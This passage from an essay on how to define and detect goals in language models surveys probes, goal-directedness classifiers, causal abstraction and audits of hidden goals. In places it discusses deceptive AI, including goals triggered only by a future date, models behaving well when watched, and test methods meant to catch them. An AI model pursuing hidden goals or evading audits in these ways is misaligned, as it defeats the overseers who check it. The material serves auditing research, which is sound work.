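On most theories, a state's role makes it a desire rather than a belief. Chalmers groups the principles that theories use to assign content into two kinds. Information principles assign content based on what tends to cause a state, and use principles assign it based on what the state goes on to do. Under the use principle for desire, content depends on what a system's actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. This is similar to the version of dispositionalism that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Dispositionalists and representationalists therefore both connect desire to action, but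 representationalists add that an internal state with the right content has to be responsible for the action.

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a thought log, a system that takes the computational facts about a model and lists its attitudes over time. A simple log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with 80 percent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A fuller log would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. No log could include every attitude, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that "it is raining or pigs fly" and infinitely many similar claims. The log would have to include only the attitudes that are active or matter most.

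This restriction is awkward for claims about hidden goals. Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would encode in its weights. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is an inactive attitude. A goal that becomes active only in 2024 might be absent from every log researchers made from prompts dated 2023. A log of active goals would therefore have the same gap as the tests it came from, unless researchers could also read goals from the weights.

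Existing methods are some way from producing such a log. To train a probe, researchers need examples with known answers. These are easy to get when the question is whether a square on a board is black, but much harder to get when the question is what a model wants, because that is what the researchers are trying to find out. Chalmers notes that probing does not obviously extend to goals without independent information about them. If that information comes from behaviour, the probe also depends on behavioural evidence, which is Friedman and Duede's central criticism of probing. A model's written reasoning is already in words and may even include statements of its goals, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of what the model is doing.

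### Conditions for an internal belief

Even with beliefs, researchers need some way to tell whether a probe has found one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start from the fact that the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work well on language models. An economist can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows, and seeing which bet the person picks. A language model can't receive the dollar, and might not care about it if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in deciding what to output. They give four conditions for such a state:

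- Accuracy: the state should mark true sentences as true and false ones as false, at least on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together logically, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: the model should represent truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

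A state can meet each condition to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. The paper says that language models may have no such states, and that talking about their beliefs would then probably not be very useful.

Early truth probes had a problem with coherence. A coherent probe that accepts "Paris is in France" should reject "Paris is not in France", but the same two philosophers had found in previous work that probes trained on plain statements failed on the negated versions. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that the failure persisted even when the training data included negated sentences. One possible reason is that a probe can learn something that only correlates with truth in its training examples, such as whether most people believe the sentence.

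Later work fixed some of these problems. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites, and when the model was larger. Probes trained instead to recognise likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where false sentences tended to be likelier than true ones, which suggests that the models represent something about truth beyond how plausible a sentence sounds.

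*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traces the failure to particular layers of a model. Probes trained on simple factual statements sorted new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they got negated statements backwards. The usual score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On negated statements, the score in these layers was close to 0. The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers represent the link between Paris and France before the model has processed the "not" in "Paris is not in France". A lie detector built on those early layers would look excellent in any test that left out negated statements.

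How well a truth probe works depends on the model as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the conclusion that probes inherently fail on negation, and proposes that success depends more on the model than on the type of probe. If so, a probe that works on one model may need to be checked again on another.

### Matching conditions for a goal

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions are for beliefs, and they need some changes before they can apply to goals.

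Accuracy is the standard that changes the most when applied to goals instead of beliefs. A thermostat set to 70 degrees in a 60-degree room isn't inaccurate, because a goal is about how things should be, not how they are. Researchers would therefore have to compare a supposed goal state with what the system works towards, given what it believes, rather than with the facts. To do this, they would need to know the system's beliefs first.

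This view requires less coherence among goals, since it is normal to want to lose weight and also want cake. But goals should combine sensibly with each other and with new information. In an example from Abel and Ho, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will go on practice runs, but will lengthen them gradually. If she learns that stretching helps prevent injuries, she will start to stretch.

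Uniformity would require the same state to guide the model across tasks, wordings and conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change the output. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent, such as one that wants to win at chess and another that wants to write a poem, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the outputs. If each conversation creates a new agent, an auditor who finds a goal in one conversation learns little about the next, but a single underlying goal would be well worth finding.

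Programs that use language models to carry out long tasks give better evidence of planning than chat does. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user's prompt sets the program's goals, that each session starts without memories of the last, and that several stages of training and instruction all influence what the program does. Its behavior may therefore come from a mix of tendencies rather than a single set of goals.

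The condition of use requires that the supposed goal state affect what the system pursues, not just what it does next. Psychologists test whether a rat has a goal or a habit by changing the reward. Abel and Ho describe a maze in which the experimenter moves the water to a new place. If the rat stops running to the old place after very little training, psychologists count this as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, it is probably acting out of habit. The equivalent test for a model would be to edit the supposed goal state and see whether the model finds suitable ways to pursue the new goal in situations where nobody has trained it to do so.

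Researchers have found states that come close to this on a very small scale. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku showing that, when it writes poetry, features for a rhyming word become active before the model writes the line that leads up to that word. The state represents a word the model hasn't written yet and seems to influence the words before it. But it lasts for only one line, and a goal that matters for safety would have to last much longer.

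### Xu and Rivera's classifier

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect whether a system is goal-directed without first choosing a goal to look for. They reason that a goal-directed policy should do nearly as well as possible for many different reward functions, which assign numbers to states or to moves between states. Their method has three steps:

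- Produce one set of policies by choosing actions at random.
- Produce an equally large set by making up random reward functions and finding a nearly optimal policy for each.
- Train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a given policy came from the second set.

The goal-directedness of a policy is then

G = p / (1 − p)

By Bayes' rule, when the two sets are the same size, G equals the probability of getting the policy by pursuing a random reward divided by the probability of getting it by choosing actions at random. If p is 0.8, G is 4, so the policy is four times as likely to come from the first process as from the second. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, where only a few states give any reward, because a system has to look further ahead to reach them.

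A language model has no short list of states and actions, so Xu and Rivera used an analogous setup. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Dense training used every token (a word or piece of a word) in each example, while sparse training used one token chosen at random. They trained a classifier on the fine-tuned models' activations and tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. The classifier distinguished sparse from dense training and placed models trained on ten tokens in between.

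This shows that a model's activations reflect how it was trained. Whether they show goal-directedness is much less clear, since learning from one token at a time doesn't obviously give a model more of a goal than learning from all of them. Xu and Rivera also tested the classifiers in a taxi game with 500 states. They took policies trained to pick up and deliver passengers, and altered about 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A measure of goal-directedness should have fallen, but the classifiers' ratings stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera took this as evidence that the classifiers were measuring something else, such as how often the taxi stayed where it was.

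The classifier can work on internal activations, but its definition of goal-directedness comes from Dennett's intentional stance. Even a perfect version would use those activations to predict how well a goal describes the model. It would also measure only how goal-directed the model is, not whether its goal is to deliver passengers or to run them over.

### GPT-OSS-20B on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for the internal states behind a model's behaviour on one task. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, a text map of a grid showing walls, open squares, the model's own position and a goal square. They prompted the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model reasoned briefly and chose a direction.

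They first tested behaviour, on 300 grids with ten attempts at each. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7 percent on 15 × 15 grids. It also fell as the researchers added walls, to 66.6 percent in the most maze-like grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring a certain direction or corner.

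In another version, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

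When the model makes a wrong move on a large grid, it may not be fully pursuing the goal square, or it may be pursuing it but be mistaken about where things are. Its behaviour alone doesn't settle which explanation is right. To separate them, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained probes to predict what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. Applying the probes to every square produces a map of the grid as the model seems to represent it.

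On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, identified 39.1 percent of the squares correctly. A non-linear probe, a small neural network that can combine its inputs in more complicated ways, identified 75.7 percent. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the linear probe can only add the coordinates to the activations as extra numbers, so it can't represent the goal being on different squares in different grids. It would do badly even if the activations contained the goal's coordinates in a simple linear form. When the researchers had the probes predict the distance to the goal instead, which doesn't involve a square's coordinates, the linear probe's average error was 3.4 steps, close to the non-linear probe's 3.2.

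The non-linear probe's maps were blurry and often marked several squares near the true goal as the goal. But its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. Arghal and colleagues then worked out which moves would be optimal if the decoded map were correct. Averaged across grid sizes, 57.9 percent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4 percent on fairly open grids and 37.4 percent in mazes.

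If the goal is directly above the model but the decoded map puts it above and to the right, a move to the right is a mistake on the real grid but makes sense given the map. An observer who saw only the move might conclude that the model wasn't trying to reach the goal, whereas the map gives reason to think it was trying and had misjudged the goal's position. Looking inside the model therefore has an advantage over Everitt and colleagues' behavioural method, which separates ability from willingness by testing subtasks but doesn't show what the model took the situation to be when it made a particular move.

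The 57.9 percent has to be set against moves that went the other way, which were right on the real grid but wrong on the decoded map. The reported rates allow a rough count per 1,000 moves:

| Grid size | Wrong on the real grid | Of these, right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map | Of these, right on the real grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 27 | 13 | 99 | 86 |
| 15 × 15 | 213 | 128 | 215 | 131 |

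On small grids, the map accounts for 13 mistakes but makes 86 good moves look like mistakes. On large grids the two numbers are about equal, so the map predicts the model's moves no better than the real grid does. A map that captured what the model was acting on should predict those moves better than the real grid.

Arghal and colleagues attribute this partly to the method, because picking the single likeliest position for the agent and for the goal ignores the map's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps fitted the model's moves better than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also gives any move more chances to count as right. On an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so some moves that are wrong on the real grid would be right even on a map with the goal in a random place. Arghal and colleagues don't report how many.

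The activations also contained information about future moves. A decoder that read them just after the model had finished reasoning predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best decoder for the next five moves used activations from before the reasoning and got all five right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

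None of this shows that the decoded map causes the model's moves. To test that, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that called for different moves, and patched activations from one into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once did change it, when done either at the grid text or just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid text is close to giving the model a different grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread across layers, and they leave the causal question open. The decoded map has not yet qualified as a belief by Fodor's standard or by Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use.

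The study is even further from finding a goal. The prompt stated the goal, so nobody had to discover it. The probe's "goal" category gives the location of the goal square. In Chalmers's terms, this is closer to a belief about the grid than to a desire to reach the square, since a model told to avoid the square would also need to represent its position. Researchers could look for the desire by keeping the grid the same, changing the instruction from reaching the square to avoiding it, and testing which internal states change and whether editing them changes the route. The useless key would be an even better subject, because the model went after it without being told to, but the researchers trained their map probes on grids without keys.

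## The view that goals are higher-level properties of the whole system

A flock of birds turns because each bird follows simple rules, such as steering towards the average heading of its neighbours. Nobody could discover this by dissecting one bird. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) uses flocking as an example of something that scientists have to observe as a whole before they can explain it.

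On the non-reductive view, a model's goal belongs to the whole system. That could be why patching a single layer never changed the model's move in Arghal and colleagues' experiments. But a reductionist could also accept that result, since an internal state can be spread over many layers.

The view also differs from interpretationism, because a property of the whole system can depend on how the system produces its behaviour, whereas Dennett's patterns are in the behaviour itself. Someone who holds the non-reductive view can therefore deny that Block's lookup-table machine wants money without claiming that desires are separate states inside the head.

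### Multiple realisability and supervenience

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. He used multiple realisability, the idea that different mechanisms can implement the same property. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, he pointed out that humans, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If pain were a type of brain state, all these animals would have to be in the same physical and chemical state whenever they were in pain, and never otherwise, which Putnam thought very unlikely.

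The same argument applies to goals. A person, a 1990s chess program and a neural network can all try to win a game of chess, but it is hard to think of a physical state that all three would share only when trying to win.

Krakauer and colleagues give the example of barn owls and gerbils, which can both tell in the dark whether a sound came from the left or the right. In the owl's brain, some nerve fibres delay the signal from one ear, and other cells detect when it coincides with the signal from the other ear. Gerbils use a different algorithm and a different circuit. A scientist who knew only the owl's circuit and looked for it in a gerbil would wrongly conclude that gerbils couldn't locate sounds.

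Rajcic and Søgaard also raise the more radical possibility that one system implements the same state in different ways at different times. A brain recovering from an injury, for example, may use different tissue for the same function. If a language model implemented a goal with one set of features when writing English and another when writing code, an auditor who removed the first set would leave the goal in place.

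Multiple realisability might seem to make goals float free of mechanisms, but most people who accept it also accept supervenience. Goals supervene on a system and its surroundings if there can be no difference in goals without some difference in the system or its surroundings. If B stands for all the facts about a system and its surroundings, and G(B) for its goals, then

B₁ = B₂ implies G(B₁) = G(B₂)

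The implication doesn't run the other way, because by multiple realisability two different sets of facts can go with the same goal.

The surroundings matter because a goal can be about something outside the system. Suppose two identical copies of a model receive the same prompt: "Keep the account holder's bills paid." One works for Ana and the other for Ben. They are trying to get different people's bills paid, although nothing inside them differs.

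*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies supervenience to neural networks. Low-level facts about the weights and activations completely define a network, but knowing them doesn't by itself give researchers a higher-level understanding. Supervenience guarantees that the function G exists, but not that anyone can calculate it or describe it briefly.

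Supervenience implies that an exact copy of a model, in the same surroundings, has the same goals, so nobody needs to audit the copy separately. But if a developer trains the model further, supervenience gives no assurance that its goals have stayed the same, however small the change in the weights.

### Krakauer's case for starting with behaviour

New tools let neuroscientists record and switch off particular neurons. Krakauer and colleagues objected that many researchers had come to treat finding the neurons responsible for a behaviour as equivalent to understanding it. Even though scientists know every cell and connection in the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, they still only partly understand how these produce the worm's behaviour.

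In another example, Jonas and Kording treated a simulated microprocessor as a brain and three classic video games as its behaviours. They disabled transistors, recorded transistor activity, and applied other standard methods of neuroscience. None of the methods came close to recovering the simple diagram engineers can draw of how the chip works, in which it fetches an instruction, decodes it and executes it.

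Krakauer and colleagues think a bigger dataset would not have helped. The behaviour in the study was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. They would first study the games themselves (how the characters move, how the score changes and what the joystick does) and then ask how the chip does what the games require.

The study is good evidence about methods, because the researchers couldn't find the right description of the chip by starting from its transistors. But it does little to support the non-reductive view, since a chip's operation does reduce to what its transistors do.

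Krakauer and colleagues also describe a case where studying behaviour led researchers to a mechanism they had missed. Weakly electric fish sense objects through distortions in their own electric field. For years, researchers studied them by distorting the field across the whole fish, but the fish interpret such distortions as communication from other fish. Prey distort only a small part of the field. After tracking how the fish hunt, researchers also applied local distortions and found a filtering system in the hindbrain that treats the two kinds of signal differently. Researchers who look for circuits in a language model using only artificial prompts could miss mechanisms in the same way.

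Krakauer and colleagues recommend studying behaviour to work out what a system is doing, and then intervening on neurons to test what causes that behaviour.

### Friedman and Duede's tests across contexts

Friedman and Duede apply this approach to language models and call their view anti-reductionist. Their main example concerns belief. Suppose a probe finds a state that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They argue that the state might still not be a belief, because it might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating something as true in order to decide what to do.

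Acceptance depends on what is at stake, unlike belief, which depends on evidence. A family planning a house extension might believe it will probably cost less than $80,000 but still accept that figure, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If they were only betting a friend a dollar on the final bill, they would rely on their belief.

Both kinds of state can affect what a system does, occur across many topics and be fairly consistent. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false could therefore respond to either. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and then do the reverse.

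This is a good argument for testing a model in many contexts but a weaker one against probes, because a researcher could take probe readings throughout those tests. Friedman and Duede accept something close to this. They say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself, and they expect mechanistic work to be useful but not the largest part of the answer.

A model playing a jewel thief in a story may have an internal state that represents stealing a diamond and guides everything it writes. A tester would have to see what the model does when the story ends, or when it has access to a real shop's alarm system, to find out whether it has this goal or has only adopted it for the story.

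Friedman and Duede also discuss the features for rhyming words that become active in Claude before it writes a line of poetry. The philosopher Iwan Williams observed that a model that has settled on "hat" often writes a line that would also suit "cat". He took this as evidence against calling the state an intention, because someone with an intention is committed to it. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available. The finding therefore supports either reading. One could test the two readings by making "hat" unusable partway through the line and seeing how smoothly the model switches.

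They propose treating conversation as a language model's natural environment. A tester can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much earlier conversation it can see. They cite an experiment in which Geng and colleagues tested the effect of earlier conversation. The experimenters asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and recorded whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly, which a tester who always started a new conversation would have missed.

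Friedman and Duede want these tests to be severe in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that the system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis being tested were false. The calculation below shows how much severity matters. It assumes that an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one would always pass.

- If the test catches only 10 percent of models with hidden goals, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate from 10 percent to about 9 percent.
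- If it catches 99 percent of them, a pass lowers the estimate to about 0.1 percent.

The hard part is finding out how often a test would catch such a model.

Friedman and Duede think slow progress is appropriate when the stakes are high, and they acknowledge that good behaviour in one context doesn't necessarily carry over to another. This is a large concession for claims about a model's overall goals, because with their method even a severe test could show only that the model doesn't pursue its own ends in the kinds of context tested.

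Their anti-reductionism is also mainly about research methods. They largely set aside whether language models have mental states at all, so someone who thought goals were internal states could still use all their tests.

### Mechanism, behaviour and levels

Mechanistic and behavioural research are less distinct than they sound, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the contrast between them "at best, misleading". When researchers patch activations to find out what a component does, they have to watch how the model's output changes. They also use behaviour to identify what needs explaining, and it can help them choose between explanations. For example, a model that adds numbers by carrying digits should make most of its mistakes on sums that require carrying, whereas one that has memorised sums should do worst on those it has rarely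 seen.

Williams and colleagues recommend looking "down, around and up", meaning at a mechanism's parts, how they are organised, and the environment in which the whole mechanism works. They doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. In a brain, a neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism and is itself produced by a smaller mechanism of ion channels. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to know.

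For this reason they think researchers who study mechanisms can dismiss the charge of reductionism. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott made that charge in the AI Frontiers article that compares models to other complex systems. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should work from the top down, starting with large-scale properties, as meteorologists do.

Some proponents of this view argue that any explanation of an advanced model short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out unusual cases, which is often where the risks are. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much smaller model would probably do just as well. Proponents also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual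 components explain less than the way they are organised.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with a trait such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. They say this has already made models more honest and harder to attack, and has edited the models' values, without anyone understanding the mechanism.

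The compression argument is also a problem for representation engineering. A single pattern for honesty is a much shorter description than a circuit diagram, so it presumably leaves out even more of the unusual cases, and a hidden goal could easily be one of them. The method also relies on reading and changing activations, so it provides mechanistic evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott give reasons to study a model's internals at a higher level, but not to ignore them.

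### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a precise definition of what it takes for a high-level description to be true of a network. The definition starts with causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. Neural networks and simple algorithms are both causal models, but a network has a huge number of variables and a simple algorithm has only a few.

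Let N be the network and H the high-level model. Two translations connect them. The translation τ takes a complete state of the network to a state of H, and ω takes an intervention on the network to an intervention on H. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ( Run(N with i) ) = Run( H with ω(i) )

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result therefore gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the high-level model. In constructive abstraction, the version researchers use most, each high-level variable also has its own group of neurons and a rule for reading its value from them.

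Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two digits and then adds the third. The high-level model therefore has a variable S = x + y, and its output is S + z. Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of neurons, A, carries S. The test goes like this:

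- Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
- Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at A.
- Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at A with the recorded ones.
- Make the same change to the high-level model, where S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network will also output 12.

Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. One swap isn't enough, because a different hypothesis could also predict 12. Taking the activations from a run on (4, 5, 9) instead would help to separate the possibilities:

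| What A carries | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million possible swaps at A. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if and only if the network's output matches the high-level model's every time and the same holds for the neurons that carry z.

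Researchers can run this test without explaining every neuron. One network might add x and y immediately and store a single number at A. Another might keep x and y in separate neurons at A and add all three digits at the end. Both would pass, though each would need a different rule for reading S from its neurons. The same high-level model can therefore be true of two different mechanisms, which is a form of multiple realisability that researchers can test.

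In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then swapped internal activations between inputs and measured the proportion of swaps after which the network and a high-level model gave the same output. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only their total at layer 11.

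In between, no sum of two numbers matched the network completely. The sum of the first two matched best, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to the third when it processes the second. The only hypothesis that fitted perfectly at every layer was that the network combines all three numbers at once, which is almost trivial because it includes no intermediate step. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. They got a better fit by combining several high-level models, though combinations that explained more inputs were less accurate.

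In principle, researchers could test for a goal in the same way. The high-level model would need a variable for the outcome the system pursues, another for how it represents its situation, and a rule that picks a suitable action given both. Suppose an agent on a grid is instructed to reach a red square in one run and a blue square in another. Researchers could copy the activations thought to encode the goal in the red run into the blue run. If the agent then headed for the red square, and found its way around walls that were only in the blue run, they would have good evidence that those activations carried its goal, even without knowing how it plans a route.

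But an interchange intervention can use only states that some actual input produces, so, like Chalmers's thought log, it would miss a goal that none of the inputs activated. Geiger and colleagues raise the general problem in their 2025 paper, where they warn that a causal variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs that researchers used to find it. They also think that an abstraction is more likely to predict behaviour on new inputs if the system itself works with the states that the abstraction picks out. (Sufficiently complicated translations can match almost any algorithm to a network that solves the same task.)

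### Four combinations of account and evidence

It would be natural to assume that people who think goals are internal parts must look for them inside the model, while people who think goals belong to the whole system can rely on behaviour. But the two questions are independent, and all four combinations make sense:

| | Mechanistic evidence needed | Mechanistic evidence not needed |
|---|---|---|
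| **Reductive account** | A paralysed patient's desire for the surgeon to stop is a brain state, and only a brain monitor could reveal it. | Genes are pieces of DNA, but Mendel inferred that they existed by counting pea plants. |
| **Non-reductive account** | Adding x and y first is a feature of a network's organisation, but only an intervention can show that the network does this. | Calling for help is something a whole person does, and an onlooker can recognise it without knowing any physiology. |

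The patient fits the usual picture of a reductionist, because every hypothesis about what she wants predicts the same behaviour.

Mendel's case is different because competing hypotheses about the internal factors behind inheritance predicted different proportions of purple and white flowers, so he could test them without a microscope. Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe a similar link between behaviour and internal structure in agents. Several theorems, known as internal model principles, show that any agent that behaves successfully in certain ways must have some corresponding internal structure. A reductionist could hope for a similar theorem that would let us infer an internal goal from behaviour. But the existing theorems don't specify how the structure appears inside the agent, or what any of its states represent.

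The adding network shows why someone with a non-reductive account might need mechanistic evidence. Many different mechanisms could add x and y first, so the order of addition isn't a fact about any particular neurons. But adding y and z first gives the same answers, so a researcher has to swap activations to find out which order the network uses.

In the last example, from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, a pedestrian sees a car accident, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who understands what he is doing can predict that he will dial another 1. His neurons and muscles might have brought him to this point in countless ways, and the onlooker doesn't need to know any of them. Friedman and Duede's approach to language models is similar, although they leave more room for mechanistic work.

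In each case, the available tests can help only if the competing hypotheses predict different results. Whether they do depends on the system and the tests as well as on what a goal is. If a model with a hidden goal would behave differently from a harmless one in at least one available test, reductionists and non-reductionists can both learn something from behaviour. Otherwise, both need more than those tests.

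The choice of account still affects how to interpret some evidence. Suppose auditors search a model thoroughly and find no component that represents a hidden goal. For a reductionist who expects a goal to be a distinct component, this is strong evidence that the model has no hidden goal. It is weaker evidence for someone who thinks the whole system could have a goal without any such component.

### Reduction within one model

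Reductionists can accept multiple realisability. Pain could be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses, just as temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a solid. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim called these local reductions and argued that they are normal in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis compared the problem to a lottery, where the claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 are consistent if 03 won this week and 61 won last week.

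This reply is particularly strong for AI audits, because an auditor usually examines one model at a time. She needs to know what having a certain goal consists in for that model, so she doesn't have to find a state that it shares with a chess program and a person.

Local reduction would be much harder if one model could carry the same goal in many different ways. Reductionists who discuss the brain point out that studies of vision in macaques have taught scientists a lot about human vision, and that brain scans of different people doing the same task show activity in the same areas. Neither would be likely if brains carried the same mental state in wildly different ways. Researchers could investigate whether language models are similarly regular by finding a goal state in one conversation and testing whether swapping it into conversations on other subjects, or in other languages, has the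 expected effect.

Kim also used multiple realisability to argue against the people who relied on it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, he argued that they must either deny that mental properties make any causal difference or identify them with physical properties. The argument seems especially forceful for a neural network, because the weights and the input already determine the probability of every possible output. If a goal is something more than the activations, it is hard to see how it could affect the output.

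A non-reductionist can answer by pointing to the network that keeps x and y in separate neurons. Changing those neurons from 4 and 5 to 3 and 6 doesn't affect the network's output, because the sum is still 9, but changing them to 4 and 6 does. The output therefore depends on the sum, not on the particular activations that make it up.

The reductionist can reply that, in this network, having a sum of 9 just means being in one of a certain set of activation states, and that listing those states is a reduction. The non-reductionist will say that only arithmetic explains why the states for 4 and 5 belong in the same set as those for 3 and 6. But they agree about which states are in the set, and either could check this by swapping the activations.

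## The view that no single kind of evidence is enough

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that looking inside models was a realistic way to become very confident that an advanced AI wasn't deceiving anyone. In May 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind, and his reasons don't depend on what a goal is.

He used to argue that anyone who wants to know whether an AI is aligned has to look at its internal computations. He reasoned that a capable deceptive AI could say whatever its testers want to hear and behave perfectly whenever someone might be watching, but that faking its own computations seemed much harder.

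Nanda came to think that this argument applies a strict standard to behavioural tests but fails to apply it to internal ones. Models pack many features into the same neurons, the tools for separating them leave errors, and researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have missed it. These problems arise even if the model does nothing to disguise its thoughts. Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubted that either kind of evidence could provide it for systems far more intelligent than people. More generally, he thought it implausible that anyone could be that confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

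He held this view tentatively, because it is a forecast about research that a breakthrough could prove wrong, and he didn't feel able to predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover. He thought that without a breakthrough, developers should collect many imperfect signals and try to improve their chances of catching a misaligned model, while accepting that they might miss one.

Nanda also thought that behavioural methods could go further than their critics assumed. Testers can do more than ask questions and read the answers:

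- They can have another model read the tested model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. The reasoning may be misleading, but on tasks near the limit of its ability a model probably needs to write down intermediate steps.
- They can edit that reasoning, so that the model seems to have already concluded that it isn't in a test.
- They can question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, since the copies can't coordinate their stories.
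- They can train a copy to be more forthcoming, or give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave and see whether it takes it.

Other researchers have objected that some of these methods may look better in published experiments than they will in practice. The experimenters trained hidden goals into models but did little to make the models' answers look innocent. A company trains its product to come across as a friendly assistant, so the product's answers may reveal less than its internals do. Future models may also reason in activations instead of words, which would leave no written reasoning to read.

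### What changed at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now picks problems that matter for safety and judges methods by how well they do on specific tasks.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the tools used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It judged them mainly by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features could support a conclusion about the model. The researchers learned more when they tested predictions. For instance, they expected a probe built on a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not.

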